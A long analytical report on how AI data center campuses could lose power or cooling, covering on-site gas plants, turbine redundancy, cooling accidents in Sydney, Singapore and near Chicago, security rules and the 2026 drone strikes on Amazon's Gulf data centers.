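The estimates for computing equipment come from three Epoch AI profiles, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Colossus 2* and *Meta Hyperion*. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. It reports in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that about 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real figure for Colossus 2 is probably between 680 and 1,320 MW.

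Outsiders can misjudge how much capacity is running even at a closely watched site. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* put Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 GW. Five days later, Epoch AI roughly halved the figure in its *Changelog* because a post by Oracle implied that fewer buildings were working than satellite images had suggested. Oracle said in September that it had delivered 618 MW, three quarters of the total, but nobody has confirmed the rest.

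Abilene's developer, Crusoe, applied for a permit to build a 360 MW gas plant five months before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, and Texas approved it in six days, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Cleanview adds that Crusoe then ordered 29 turbines with a total capacity of about 1 GW. Crusoe did not say where it would put them, but Cleanview thinks most of them could be for Abilene, perhaps as the main supply until the grid connection grows.

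The evidence that Colossus 2 is islanded is indirect. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists 300 MW of grid power at the older Colossus 1 and none at Colossus 2. An update from the Memphis utility, cited by Epoch AI, mentions power requests for Colossus 2, so the campus may get a grid connection later.

Hyperion's plans have grown fastest. Meta first wanted three gas plants and now wants ten, according to *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026). Together, the ten would generate more than 7 GW, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*. Meta says the campus will eventually reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence of that at this site alone. Epoch AI expects the first phase in January 2028 and assumes that the first three gas plants, which total 2,262 MW, will serve as backup. Hyperion's request for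 1,800 MW from the grid means it will still depend on the utility and its transmission lines.

### Why developers build power plants

Developers build their own plants mostly to avoid the years-long wait for a grid connection. Epoch AI reports that at least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas for this reason, which probably raises their cost. Two of these, in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, will run on gas microgrids (small grids that serve a single site) with a combined 4.2 GW, nearly half of the total planned for the seven sites. xAI also installed turbines at Colossus 2 to get power quickly, and Epoch AI suggests that it put them in Mississippi because approval might come sooner there.

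Meta's plants have more to do with who pays for the power. Marshall (2026) reports in *Meta plans 7 new gas plants to power massive Louisiana data center* that Meta agreed with the utility, Entergy Louisiana, to fund seven more gas plants. Earlier that month, Meta and six other technology companies had made a pledge, endorsed by the White House, to build, provide or buy the power their data centers need.

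Security is not among these reasons. In its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its share offering, SpaceX says it relies "significantly on natural gas and gas turbine technology" and describes this reliance as a limit on its growth, since it needs affordable gas, available turbines and favorable regulation. It separately lists sabotage, terrorism and war among the things that could interrupt its data centers, satellites and launch sites, but does not claim that having its own turbines makes any of them less likely.

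The US Justice Department called the Colossus 2 turbines a national security matter when it tried to end a lawsuit over their pollution. It argued that the Pentagon and other agencies rely on AI tools, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. That is a reason to keep the campus running, but it doesn't show whether the turbines make the campus safer from attack.

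### From transmission lines to gas pipelines

An islanded campus needs no transmission line or utility control room, and a regional blackout does not directly affect it. China's footholds in American utilities would be of little use against one. An attacker could still target the campus's transformers and breakers, but would have to find a way into that company's equipment, and access gained years ago for another purpose probably wouldn't help.

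The campus also gives up the grid as a backup. If a generator fails, staff can only start another one or shut down some equipment. Poland's grid could have kept running without the wind and solar farms attacked in December 2025, but a campus disconnected from the grid has only the spare capacity it has built.

Gas is also harder to store than diesel. A simple gas turbine turns a little over a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so 1 GW of continuous output takes very roughly 220 million cubic feet of gas a day. Even as a liquid, that is about 2.7 million gallons. A campus could store some, but normally it depends on the pipeline from hour to hour. Some turbines can switch to diesel if the gas stops, but the owner must then refill the tanks by truck.

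Plant controls also matter more at an islanded campus. A large grid spreads the sudden swings in a training cluster's demand over hundreds of power plants, but an islanded campus has to absorb swings of several hundred megawatts by itself. Turbines respond too slowly to do this alone, so batteries absorb much of each swing. The batteries and the software that coordinates them with the turbines have to work all the time, whereas a conventional data center needs its batteries only when the grid fails.

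A campus with two power supplies, like Abilene, is better able to withstand losing one if the other can carry the full load. If the remaining supply covers only a third of the load, staff could keep the cooling running and save a checkpoint, but they would have to stop most of the chips.

### Why spare turbines are not enough

Owners of islanded plants usually install more turbines than they need, to cover breakdowns and maintenance. The spare turbines work well when failures are independent, but they don't help if the plant loses something that all the turbines share.

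Suppose a campus needs ten turbines, and each has a 5 percent chance of being out of service at any moment. With exactly ten turbines, the chance that at least one is out, leaving the campus short of power, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With twelve turbines, the campus is short only if three or more are out at once, which happens about 2 percent of the time. With fourteen, it is short 0.04 percent of the time.

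Now suppose that all of them burn gas from one pipeline, which has a 1 percent chance of being out. The chance of a shortage becomes

P(shortage) = q + (1 − q) × P(too many turbines out)

where q is the chance that the pipeline is out.

| Turbines installed (ten needed) | Chance of a shortage, turbine failures only | With a shared pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 41% |
| 12 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 14 | 0.04% | 1.04% |

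However many turbines the owner adds, getting the last column below 1 percent requires a second fuel, a second pipeline or a grid connection. One bad update or one intruder could also stop all fourteen turbines if they run identical software, so using a different control system for some of them may help more than adding two turbines.

These percentages describe only accidents. If someone cuts off the gas on purpose, q equals 1 for as long as the gas stays off, and the spares make no difference. A plant with an excellent reliability record can therefore still be a good target.

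Nobody outside the company can say how many spare generators Colossus 2 has. Cleanview counts about 1,300 MW of generating capacity there. Epoch AI usually multiplies its estimate of the computing equipment's power use by up to 1.4 to allow for cooling and other overhead, which puts peak demand at about 1,320 MW. That estimate is uncertain, and actual demand could be as low as 950 MW or as high as 1,850 MW.

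### Texas in February 2021

The best-known case of gas and electricity failing together came during a winter storm in Texas in February 2021. Wells and processing equipment froze, and the state's gas production fell by almost half within days. Many power plants froze too, and others could not get enough fuel. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to disconnect customers to keep the grid from collapsing. The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW of demand and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

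The power and gas failures made each other worse. Gas companies need electricity to process and move gas, and utilities disconnected some of their facilities along with other customers, which left power plants with even less fuel. FERC and NERC found in a joint investigation that frozen equipment was the main cause of the power plant failures, followed by fuel supply problems.

An off-grid gas-powered campus would have escaped ERCOT's cuts, but the gas shortage could still have shut it down. A campus with both gas and grid power might have lost both within hours. Anyone who treats the two as independent backups will therefore overestimate their combined reliability, at least in severe cold. Three of the seven Stargate sites are in Texas. The state has since required power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for winter, so a storm of the same strength would probably do less harm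 today.

An attacker could in principle exploit the same link, because a long regional blackout might reduce the gas supply even to campuses that draw no power from the grid. But the attacker would again have to harm millions of people to disrupt one customer. The Texas shortage eased once the weather warmed, so it would have delayed a training run by days.

### How long a new turbine takes

An attack that destroyed the generating equipment would stop a campus for much longer. Cleanview reports that the wait for combined-cycle turbines, the large, efficient machines that supply much of the American grid, has grown to as much as seven years. The wait for some large gas turbines is more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

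AI developers avoid most of this wait by buying smaller machines. Crusoe chose aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines, and Cleanview's satellite images show that construction of the turbines at Abilene took 13 months. xAI has installed turbines on trailers even faster. The plaintiffs in the pollution lawsuit counted at least 27 in early April 2026, and emails from regulators showed 59 by July, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. If the April count was complete, the company added 32 turbines in about three months. It may have ordered them long before, so a company that had to find new turbines after an attack could take longer.

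Small turbines also limit the damage from losing one. The 27 turbines in the lawsuit had a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, or about 18 MW each, while each of Hyperion's first three will have about 750 MW. An attacker trying to stop a gigawatt campus that runs on small turbines would need a large operation to destroy dozens of them, or would have to hit something they share.

If an attacker destroyed a whole plant, the campus could be out for more than six months. SpaceX said in August 2026 that it would replace its unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. SpaceX has a great deal of money and every reason to hurry, and it has started making turbine blades itself to speed up production. A government could shorten the wait by sending mobile turbines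 from elsewhere, but another customer would then have to go without them.

### Who else an attack would affect

An islanded campus makes it somewhat easier to satisfy the attacker's fourth premise, that he can bear the consequences. If he stops its power plant, no household or hospital loses electricity, so the attack is easier to present as a limited act against one company. Delaney wanted AI data centers in remote places for much the same reason. The effects of cutting off the gas are harder to confine to the campus, since the same pipeline may supply homes and other power plants. At Hyperion, the new plants will belong to a public electricity system, and an attack on them could affect other customers in Louisiana.

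One campus may supply computing to several companies. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software, as users of Colossus 2 alongside xAI. A state that attacked the campus to slow one of them would also take computing from the others. If the Justice Department is right about the Pentagon's reliance on AI tools, Washington might see the outage as more than commercial damage.

A court ruling may be a more immediate threat to the electricity at Colossus 2 than sabotage. Nearby residents have complained of a constant hum from the turbines since August 2025. In March 2026, Mississippi regulators unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines, as Stribling reports in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. These are to replace 27 turbines that xAI had installed without permits, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants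 xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. The new turbines would generate about 1,200 MW, according to the NAACP's *Comment on Draft Clean Air Act Prevention of Significant Deterioration Construction Permit*.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April over the unpermitted turbines. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of temporary turbines were still powering the expansion in September. On October 30 a federal judge rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, and let the case proceed. She had not ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction. If she orders xAI to turn off the turbines before the permanent plant is ready, an islanded campus will have no grid supply to fall back on.

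### Are digital power systems easier to defend?

Harry Krejsa, director of studies at the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology, thinks the construction boom could make electricity more secure. He helped write military doctrine for offensive cyber operations and led the work on the Biden administration's National Cyber Strategy. In *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, he describes the existing grid as digital tools on an analog foundation that was not designed for today's connections. Attackers exploit the places where old and new equipment meet.

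Newer systems such as batteries, smart inverters and on-site generation were designed around software. Their makers can include modern security features and fix flaws with updates, while a flaw in a utility's older device may remain for decades. Krejsa also argues that a grid with many small sources can isolate a disturbance before it spreads.

He sees a further advantage in technologies that need little or no fuel, such as nuclear power, geothermal wells, and solar power with batteries. His main example is a naval blockade of American allies in Asia, but the point also applies to a gas-powered campus, which can lose its fuel in a day. Gas is the chosen fuel for all three campuses here, so they get only part of the protection he describes.

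But every device with software and a network connection is another place from which someone can control the power supply remotely, unlike an old switch that a worker has to turn by hand. A maker that can send a security fix to a thousand batteries can also send them a harmful command, and so can anyone who takes over its update system. Chinese-made inverters raise the same worry.

Krejsa concedes much of this in his House testimony, *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* (2025). He describes many of the new energy developers as smaller and less experienced in security than traditional utilities, and warns that they are installing complex software-controlled systems without adequate intelligence about threats. He is particularly worried about batteries, because the grid increasingly depends on them and China makes most of them. He also expects the AI boom to make the power supply a more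 attractive target, because electricity has become the "strategic chokepoint" in the AI race.

Krejsa's case is strongest on updates and weakest on isolation, at least for a single campus. A national grid can cut off a faulty section and keep the rest running, but an islanded campus may have only one section. Whether updates help depends on who controls them. An owner who tests each update before installing it, and who can run the plant with the outside connection shut off, gets most of the benefit Krejsa describes and avoids much of the risk. An owner who gives every supplier permanent remote access may be worse off than a utility with old equipment.

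*AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small solar-powered grid that serves an AI data center. In the simulation, interference with the power equipment and with the data center's demand could make the supply unstable when the two coincided at certain times, although neither did so alone. Security teams for the computers and for the power plant would therefore need to share what they observe, since each might dismiss its half of the attack as harmless. The simulated attacker already has access to the power controls, and gaining that access would be a large part of the work in a real attack. The model also leaves out gas turbines, whose heavy spinning parts help steady a small grid.

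### Which federal security rules apply

Krejsa estimates that only 10 to 20 percent of the American electricity system is under federal cybersecurity oversight. His figure comes from a 2019 Government Accountability Office report, published before anyone had built a gigawatt AI campus. Power plants on the customer's side of the utility meter may lower the share further.

NERC's mandatory security standards protect the bulk electric system, which is roughly the high-voltage network and the larger plants that feed it. The definition of that system excludes generators behind the meter that serve the customer's own demand, as long as they supply no more than about 75 MW to the grid and the customer has arranged for standby power. A campus plant with a grid connection can therefore fall outside the standards if it exports little power. An islanded plant is not part of an interconnected system,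 so the federal law behind the standards does not apply to it. The standards do apply to a utility's large plants, such as those for Hyperion, though the stricter requirements for power plants generally begin at 1,500 MW in one location.

A 1 GW plant that serves one campus can therefore have fewer federal security duties than a 100 MW plant that sells to the grid. This makes sense if the rules are meant to keep one plant's failure from spreading to other customers, since an islanded plant's failure cannot spread, but less sense if the government regards the campus as a national asset. The gas supply has separate rules. Since 2021, the Transportation Security Administration has issued cybersecurity directives to the operators of pipelines it considers critical.

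Without a federal requirement, the buyer decides how secure the plant will be. Krejsa wants large cloud companies to use their purchasing power to demand better security from energy suppliers, because few other businesses understand both electricity markets and Chinese hacking. Cloud companies also have a stronger motive than most utility customers, since a company that owns an islanded plant loses its computing when the plant stops. But these companies chose on-site gas because they were in a hurry, and a supplier that can deliver turbines this year has little need to accept strict security terms.

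## Cooling failures and how fast they stop computing

A campus that generates its own power can still overheat while every turbine is running. No state is publicly known to have stopped an AI cluster by attacking its cooling, so the evidence comes from accidents. In Sydney, Singapore and a suburb of Chicago, cooling failures shut down conventional data centers and disrupted their customers for ten hours or more. These accidents are better evidence than the Virginia grid faults for the second premise, that losing the supply stops the computing, because batteries and generators probably kept most of the machines in Virginia running.

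### Claims of attacks on cooling

The closest reports of such an attack are weak evidence. BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, a consultancy article, describes a breach of building systems that took a midsized company's data center offline for several hours. It attributes the breach to ordinary weaknesses such as poor monitoring and human error, and the case may be a composite. Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident*, a commentary, claims that control-system incidents have shut down or damaged data centers, including their chillers. But it also counts the Sydney outage, which began with lightning, as a control-system incident, so its count evidently includes accidents.

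In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official now at FTI Consulting, warns that "people aren't thinking about" cooling and other building equipment. The article gives no example of a successful attack through this equipment.

An attack through the controls could look like a malfunction, so someone may have tried one without the public hearing about it. It is less likely that anyone has secretly stopped a large AI campus for months, because its users would have noticed.

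### Sydney, Singapore and Chicago

On the evening of August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from Microsoft's data centers in Sydney, and the voltage dipped. Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, citing Microsoft's review, reports that the dip shut down chillers at several buildings and that 13 of them did not restart by themselves. The three people on duty who could reset them went from roof to roof. By the time they reached the last five, the water in the cooling loop was too hot for them to restart, because a chiller blocks its own restart above a certain water temperature to avoid damage.

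Those five chillers served two halls. Microsoft's monitoring detected storage and database failures 109 minutes after the dip, according to the timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). Some machines shut down automatically, and staff turned off the rest remotely just under three hours after the dip. Once the servers stopped heating the water, it cooled enough for the chillers to restart 38 minutes later.

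The Singapore outage began on October 14, 2023, during a planned upgrade. Equinix, which owns the data center, said a contractor wrongly sent a signal that cut off the tanks of chilled water, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Equinix blames Singapore outage on third party contractor*. The halls warmed up, and the computers of two banks, DBS and Citibank, shut down. A minister told parliament that customers could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions, according to Mondo Visione's *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023). He said the first failures came at 2:54 p.m. but did not say when the contractor made the mistake. Both banks had backup data centers, but network faults kept them from recovering fully there.

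The failure near Chicago developed much more slowly, and the site never lost power. CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, keeps its main computers at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois. The cooling system there was overloaded because staff and contractors had not drained the cooling towers properly before a freeze, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CME says the first repairs made the problem worse and led several chillers to fail.

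CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 a.m. Central time on November 27, 2025, according to a confidential analysis described in Bloomberg Government's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME halted trading at 8:41 that evening, more than 16 hours later, although the article puts the gap at about 12. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that the temperature inside had by then passed 38 °C (100 °F) despite the frigid weather. CME could have moved to a backup site near New York but stayed because it expected a short outage.

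| | Sydney, August 2023 | Singapore, October 2023 | Chicago area, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Voltage dip, then chillers that did not restart | Wrong control signal during an upgrade | Cooling towers not drained before a freeze |
| Time to shutdown | Just under 3 hours | Not reported | About 16 hours after the first warning |
| Time from first failures to recovery | 12 hours for most services, over 4 days for all | About 14 hours | More than 10 hours |
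| Hardware lost | Some storage equipment | None reported | None reported |

A 2026 failure may be closer to what an AI campus would experience. On May 7, servers in one part of Amazon's Northern Virginia region lost power "during a thermal event", according to an Amazon notice reproduced by the outage-tracking site IsDown (2026). CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* attributes the overheating to a cooling failure. Nearly five hours later, Amazon had restored power to only part of the equipment. The full recovery took 26.5 hours, according to a machine-written summary in IsDown's *Increased Error Rate and Latency* (2026). The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* notes that the region has taken on a lot of AI computing, which runs hotter, but Amazon had not yet explained why the cooling could not keep up.

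None of these outages shows how long a hall can keep running after it suddenly loses all cooling. The two Sydney halls kept some cooling, and Aurora's cooling declined over most of a day. A dense AI cluster that suddenly lost all cooling would probably stop much sooner.

### How fast the coolant heats up

Suppose coolant keeps circulating through a rack but nothing removes the heat from it. Its temperature then rises at a rate of

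temperature rise per second = heat output ÷ (coolant mass × specific heat)

Specific heat is the energy it takes to warm one kilogram by one degree Celsius, about 4,186 joules for water. The quantities that follow are illustrative and do not describe a particular campus. For a rack that produces 120 kilowatts, or 120,000 joules a second, and has 100 kg of water to absorb it, the formula gives

120,000 ÷ (100 × 4,186) ≈ 0.29 °C per second

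The water would warm by 20 °C in about 70 seconds. With 1,000 kg of water, the rate falls to 0.029 °C per second, and the same rise takes nearly 12 minutes. At 200 kilowatts, which is closer to the power of a current Nvidia rack, 100 kg of water would warm by 20 °C in about 42 seconds.

GBHackers, a security news site, warns that a data center may overheat or shut down if no backup cooling takes over within a minute. A minute is much too short an estimate for Sydney but about right for the rack with 100 kg of water.

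An air-cooled hall takes longer to overheat mainly because its racks produce less heat. A conventional rack might draw 10 kilowatts, a twelfth as much as the rack in the example, but weigh at least half as much. Each kilogram of metal therefore has far less heat to absorb, and the floor, walls and chilled water in the pipes also absorb some of the heat.

The calculation assumes that the pumps still work. If they stop, a large tank elsewhere on the site would not help, because the chips can heat only the water already in the metal plates on top of them. With 2 kg of water in a rack's plates, the formula gives a temperature rise of 14 °C per second, so the chips would have only seconds before they had to slow down or switch off.

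While the water is flowing, a tank of chilled water gives staff time to start a standby chiller, or save a checkpoint and shut down in an orderly way. It cannot replace the chillers for long. Absorbing a gigawatt of heat for ten minutes takes about 14,000 metric tons of water, or nearly six Olympic swimming pools, if the water warms by 10 °C. Absorbing it for a day would take more than 800 pools.

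### How chips protect themselves

A modern AI chip measures its own temperature and throttles itself as it nears its limit, lowering its clock speed and voltage. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, so lowering both by 20 percent cuts that power by about half (0.8 × 0.8² ≈ 0.51). If the chip keeps getting hotter, it switches off and stops producing heat almost at once.

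Throttling protects the chip but slows the training run, since one overheated hall can hold back all the others.

Microsoft says heat warnings from the equipment in Sydney triggered a shutdown "by design, to protect data durability and infrastructure health", according to Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage*. Some storage hardware was still damaged. According to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, technicians had to remove and reinstall components one at a time to find the faulty ones. They replaced several, and temporarily reinstalled some of the faulty ones to recover their data.

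Storage matters to a training campus because it holds the checkpoints. If heat ruined the only copy of a recent checkpoint, the developer could lose more working time from that than from the outage itself. A copy in another building would prevent that loss.

Euro.cz's *Vedra, z nichž se potí i datová centra* reports, citing CNBC, that extreme heat can destroy servers. It also says that Nvidia's newest AI servers can run at 45 °C, hotter than earlier models could. If an operator normally keeps the coolant well below that temperature, the servers take longer to overheat after a cooling failure. Running the coolant near the limit lets the operator do without chillers, so fewer machines can break down, but it gives up most of that extra time.

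To do lasting damage with heat, an attacker would have to defeat the chips' built-in protection as well as the cooling. Otherwise the developer would lose hours or days, far less than the months the third premise requires.

### Building controls

Operators run chillers, pumps and valves through a building management system, a kind of operational technology (OT). Faulty signals contributed to two of the three accidents. In Singapore, a wrong signal made the stored cold water useless, although the tanks were intact. In Sydney, the chillers did not restart automatically because their pumps never received the signal to run, according to Microsoft's preliminary findings, reported by iTnews. Someone who took over such a system could presumably cause a failure on purpose.

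The attacker would first have to break into the building management system, which usually belongs to the campus, not to a utility. The attack would still use the supply route, because it works by stopping the cooling, but it would require breaking into the network of the owner or a contractor. That weakens the first premise, unless the owner guards the cooling controls less carefully than the cluster, as Ferrante's remark suggests some owners do.

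In 2026, researchers found flaws in the software of climate and power equipment for data centers. These findings are not evidence of an attack, though TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption* presents them as a sign that hackers are now targeting such equipment. The makers have released fixes, according to OffSeq's *New research reveals vulnerabilities in data center equipment*. Operators still have to install them, which may mean taking a working cooling system out of service.

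Recovery could take much longer if the owner no longer trusted the controls. Facilities Dive describes a compromised building management system that took 90 days to recover, during which the occupants had to move out and the owner had to replace the system. The building does not appear to have been a data center, and a company that lost the use of a gigawatt cluster would work much faster, perhaps running the pumps by hand in the meantime. Even 90 days would be only half of Delaney's six months.

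### Dependence on water utilities

Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so a campus that removed a gigawatt of heat by evaporation would need roughly 36,000 metric tons of water a day, or 9.5 million gallons. Replacing that water would take about 1,200 large tanker trucks a day, over six times as many as supplying a campus of the same size with diesel.

A water cutoff would probably stop the computing more slowly than a pump failure, because the cooling towers and any tanks hold some water in reserve. Staff could use that time to reduce the load or save a checkpoint. The effects would be harder to confine to the data center, since homes and hospitals may depend on the same water utility.

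Some water utilities are easy to break into. Volt Typhoon has entered several, and CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Attacks* (2025) lists water systems among the targets of much less skilled groups. There are no public reports that any of these intrusions affected a data center.

A local government can also cut off a data center's water openly. Song and colleagues report that Detroit's city council passed a resolution in 2026 against data centers' unrestricted use of water, and the 12-month suspension by a nearby utility authority came amid the same opposition. The suspension is far longer than any outage in the table, but the affected data center may still have been in planning.

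Closed loops that release their heat through outdoor fans need very little water but use more electricity, especially in hot weather. Drawing outside air straight through the halls is becoming less practical, according to a study in *Scientific Reports* summarized in Mreža's *Najjeftiniji način hlađenja data centara sve je manje dostupan*. The researchers compared 45 years of hourly weather records with the recommended range for air entering a data center, 18 to 27 °C. Weather outside the recommended limits has become much more common, above all in the tropics and the southeastern United States. Operators there will have to rely more on water or refrigeration.

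### Defenses

Spare chillers, like spare turbines, can all fail from the same cause. The two Sydney halls had seven chillers and needed only four, but one voltage dip affected all seven. Spare pumps and chillers therefore help most if they have separate power supplies and controls. In a liquid-cooled hall, the pumps also need battery power, or a tank of cold water will be useless in the first seconds of an outage.

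Staff can run the cooling by hand when its control system has failed or they no longer trust it, but this is slow. Three people in Sydney could not restart 13 chillers in time, and staff at a dense AI campus might have only a few minutes. Microsoft temporarily increased the night team to seven. Data Center Dynamics reports that the company later concluded three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers that served the hottest halls. Microsoft has since changed the restart order and fixed the software so that chillers restart automatically. Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centers in the region, said the company should never use people for tasks that software can do.

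He is right about accidents, but an intruder could misuse software that starts and stops every chiller on a site. It is probably safest for each chiller to restart itself without instructions from the network, and for staff to practice taking over by hand.

Cooling controls are harder to reach when their network is separate from office computers and the internet. In January 2026, security agencies from seven countries issued guidance on limiting and securing connections to operational technology (OT), according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. NIST, the US standards agency, is revising its own guide to OT security and has a separate project on building systems. Dragos' *Data Centre Operations* recommends monitoring the control network and securing remote access. As the Singapore outage suggests, a contractor with legitimate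 access can still get past any of these barriers and make a mistake.

After the CME outage, CyrusOne brought in more cooling equipment and rewrote its cold-weather procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). John Booth, a data center consultant quoted by Data Center Dynamics, wants operators to test entire sites under simulated emergencies, including chiller failure. Such tests can still miss problems. DBS and Citibank had rehearsed the move to their backup data centers every year, but the rehearsals never revealed the network faults that delayed the actual move in October 2023.

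## The 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers in 2026 have kept parts of its cloud out of service for more than eight months, whereas the cooling accidents in Sydney, Singapore and Chicago were over within days. The strikes were a direct physical attack on the data centers, so they fall outside the supply route. They are still relevant to the first premise, because an attacker who can hit the building may have no reason to attack its electricity supply.

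Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three zones. A zone is one or more data centers and is meant to keep working when another zone fails. The data centers in the UAE and Bahrain belong to separate regions.

### From a power problem to a lost region

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. On the afternoon of March 1, one of Amazon's three zones in the UAE lost power. Amazon blamed a "localized power issue" in a notice preserved by the outage tracker IsDown (2026). By the next day, two of the UAE zones were failing, and one in Bahrain had also lost power. Amazon first told its Bahrain customers to expect recovery to take "many hours", then told them to expect at least a day, according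 to the notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

Late on March 2, US time, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another strike had landed close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the US military.

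Bahrain then lost a second zone, and the whole region became unavailable. A customer notice on IsDown dates the loss to late March, while Reuters puts it in April. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain data center and that Iranian state media, which represent one side in the war, called it "destroyed".

On September 15, Amazon said it could not restore anything customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next Bahrain update for early 2027, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. At that time, more than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five in each, according to *The Gulf’s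 AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. In mid-November, MongoDB (2026), a database company that uses Amazon's cloud, still listed the disruption as open.

The outage has therefore outlasted the six-month minimum in the Gladstone report. Outage trackers can understate its length. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, after 50 days, although Amazon never brought the region back.

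### What has kept the data centers closed

Amazon has not published a breakdown of the causes, but its notices show that even the people repairing the damage found it hard to separate the effects on buildings, power and cooling. On March 2 it said that recovery in Bahrain required repairs to the facility and its cooling and power systems, coordination with local authorities, and a check that the site was safe for staff. Each of these can delay the others. For example, crews cannot rewire a hall until they know the structure is safe.

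According to an internal Amazon document obtained by Business Insider and described by the Czech news site Centrum.cz, one UAE building had significant structural damage. Water had come in, the cooling had failed, 14 racks were out of service and five more were affected. The document describes the hit on the second building as indirect, with a small fire, although Amazon said publicly that drones had struck both buildings directly.

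Nineteen racks is a tiny share of a large data center. If the count is anywhere near complete, most of the long outage must be due to the building and its power and cooling equipment rather than to destroyed computers. But the figures are secondhand and may come from an early inspection.

The loss of outside power can explain the first hours of the outage, but hardly why it lasted into an eighth month. The fires forced the authorities to cut the power, according to Hindustan Times, and backup generators are no use in a building that firefighters need to disconnect.

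Amazon says it exhausted every option for recovering the data customers had left in Bahrain, and *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports permanent losses in both countries. Repairs will not undo the harm to those customers, but losing data does not stop a company from installing new servers.

Continuing danger has slowed the work in Bahrain, where the attacks resumed while Amazon was trying to recover. The Strait of Hormuz was also still closed at the end of April, which made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment, according to Centrum.cz. Amazon has reported no second strike on its UAE buildings, yet after six months it still could not restore one of the zones there. So repeated attacks do not seem necessary for a long outage, though the threat of them may be, because Amazon has little reason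 to fill a repaired building with expensive machines while Iran could hit it again.

### Why most customers recovered

Amazon designs its cloud so that losing one data center has little effect. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told the Associated Press that other data centers in the zone take over, usually without anyone noticing (WTOP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*). He said that losing several at once could leave too little capacity for all the work. The zones in a region are within 100 km of one another, far enough apart to keep a fire or flood from affecting several zones but close enough for one volley of drones to reach them.

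On the second day, the third zone in the UAE was still running, but for a time customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, according to TahawulTech. Amazon advised customers to move their workloads to the United States, Europe or Asia, and the UAE let some organizations send their data abroad despite its strict rules on doing so. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems overnight and announced the next day that its service was fully restored.

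In Bahrain, most customers left in the weeks between the first zone's failure and the second's. Those who stayed had few options after that. In September, MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) reported to customers that databases in Bahrain were not running, and that nobody could change them, move them or restore them from backups.

To recover, a customer needed a copy of its data outside the region and enough computers elsewhere. Most customers need few enough machines that a cloud company with dozens of regions has room for them.

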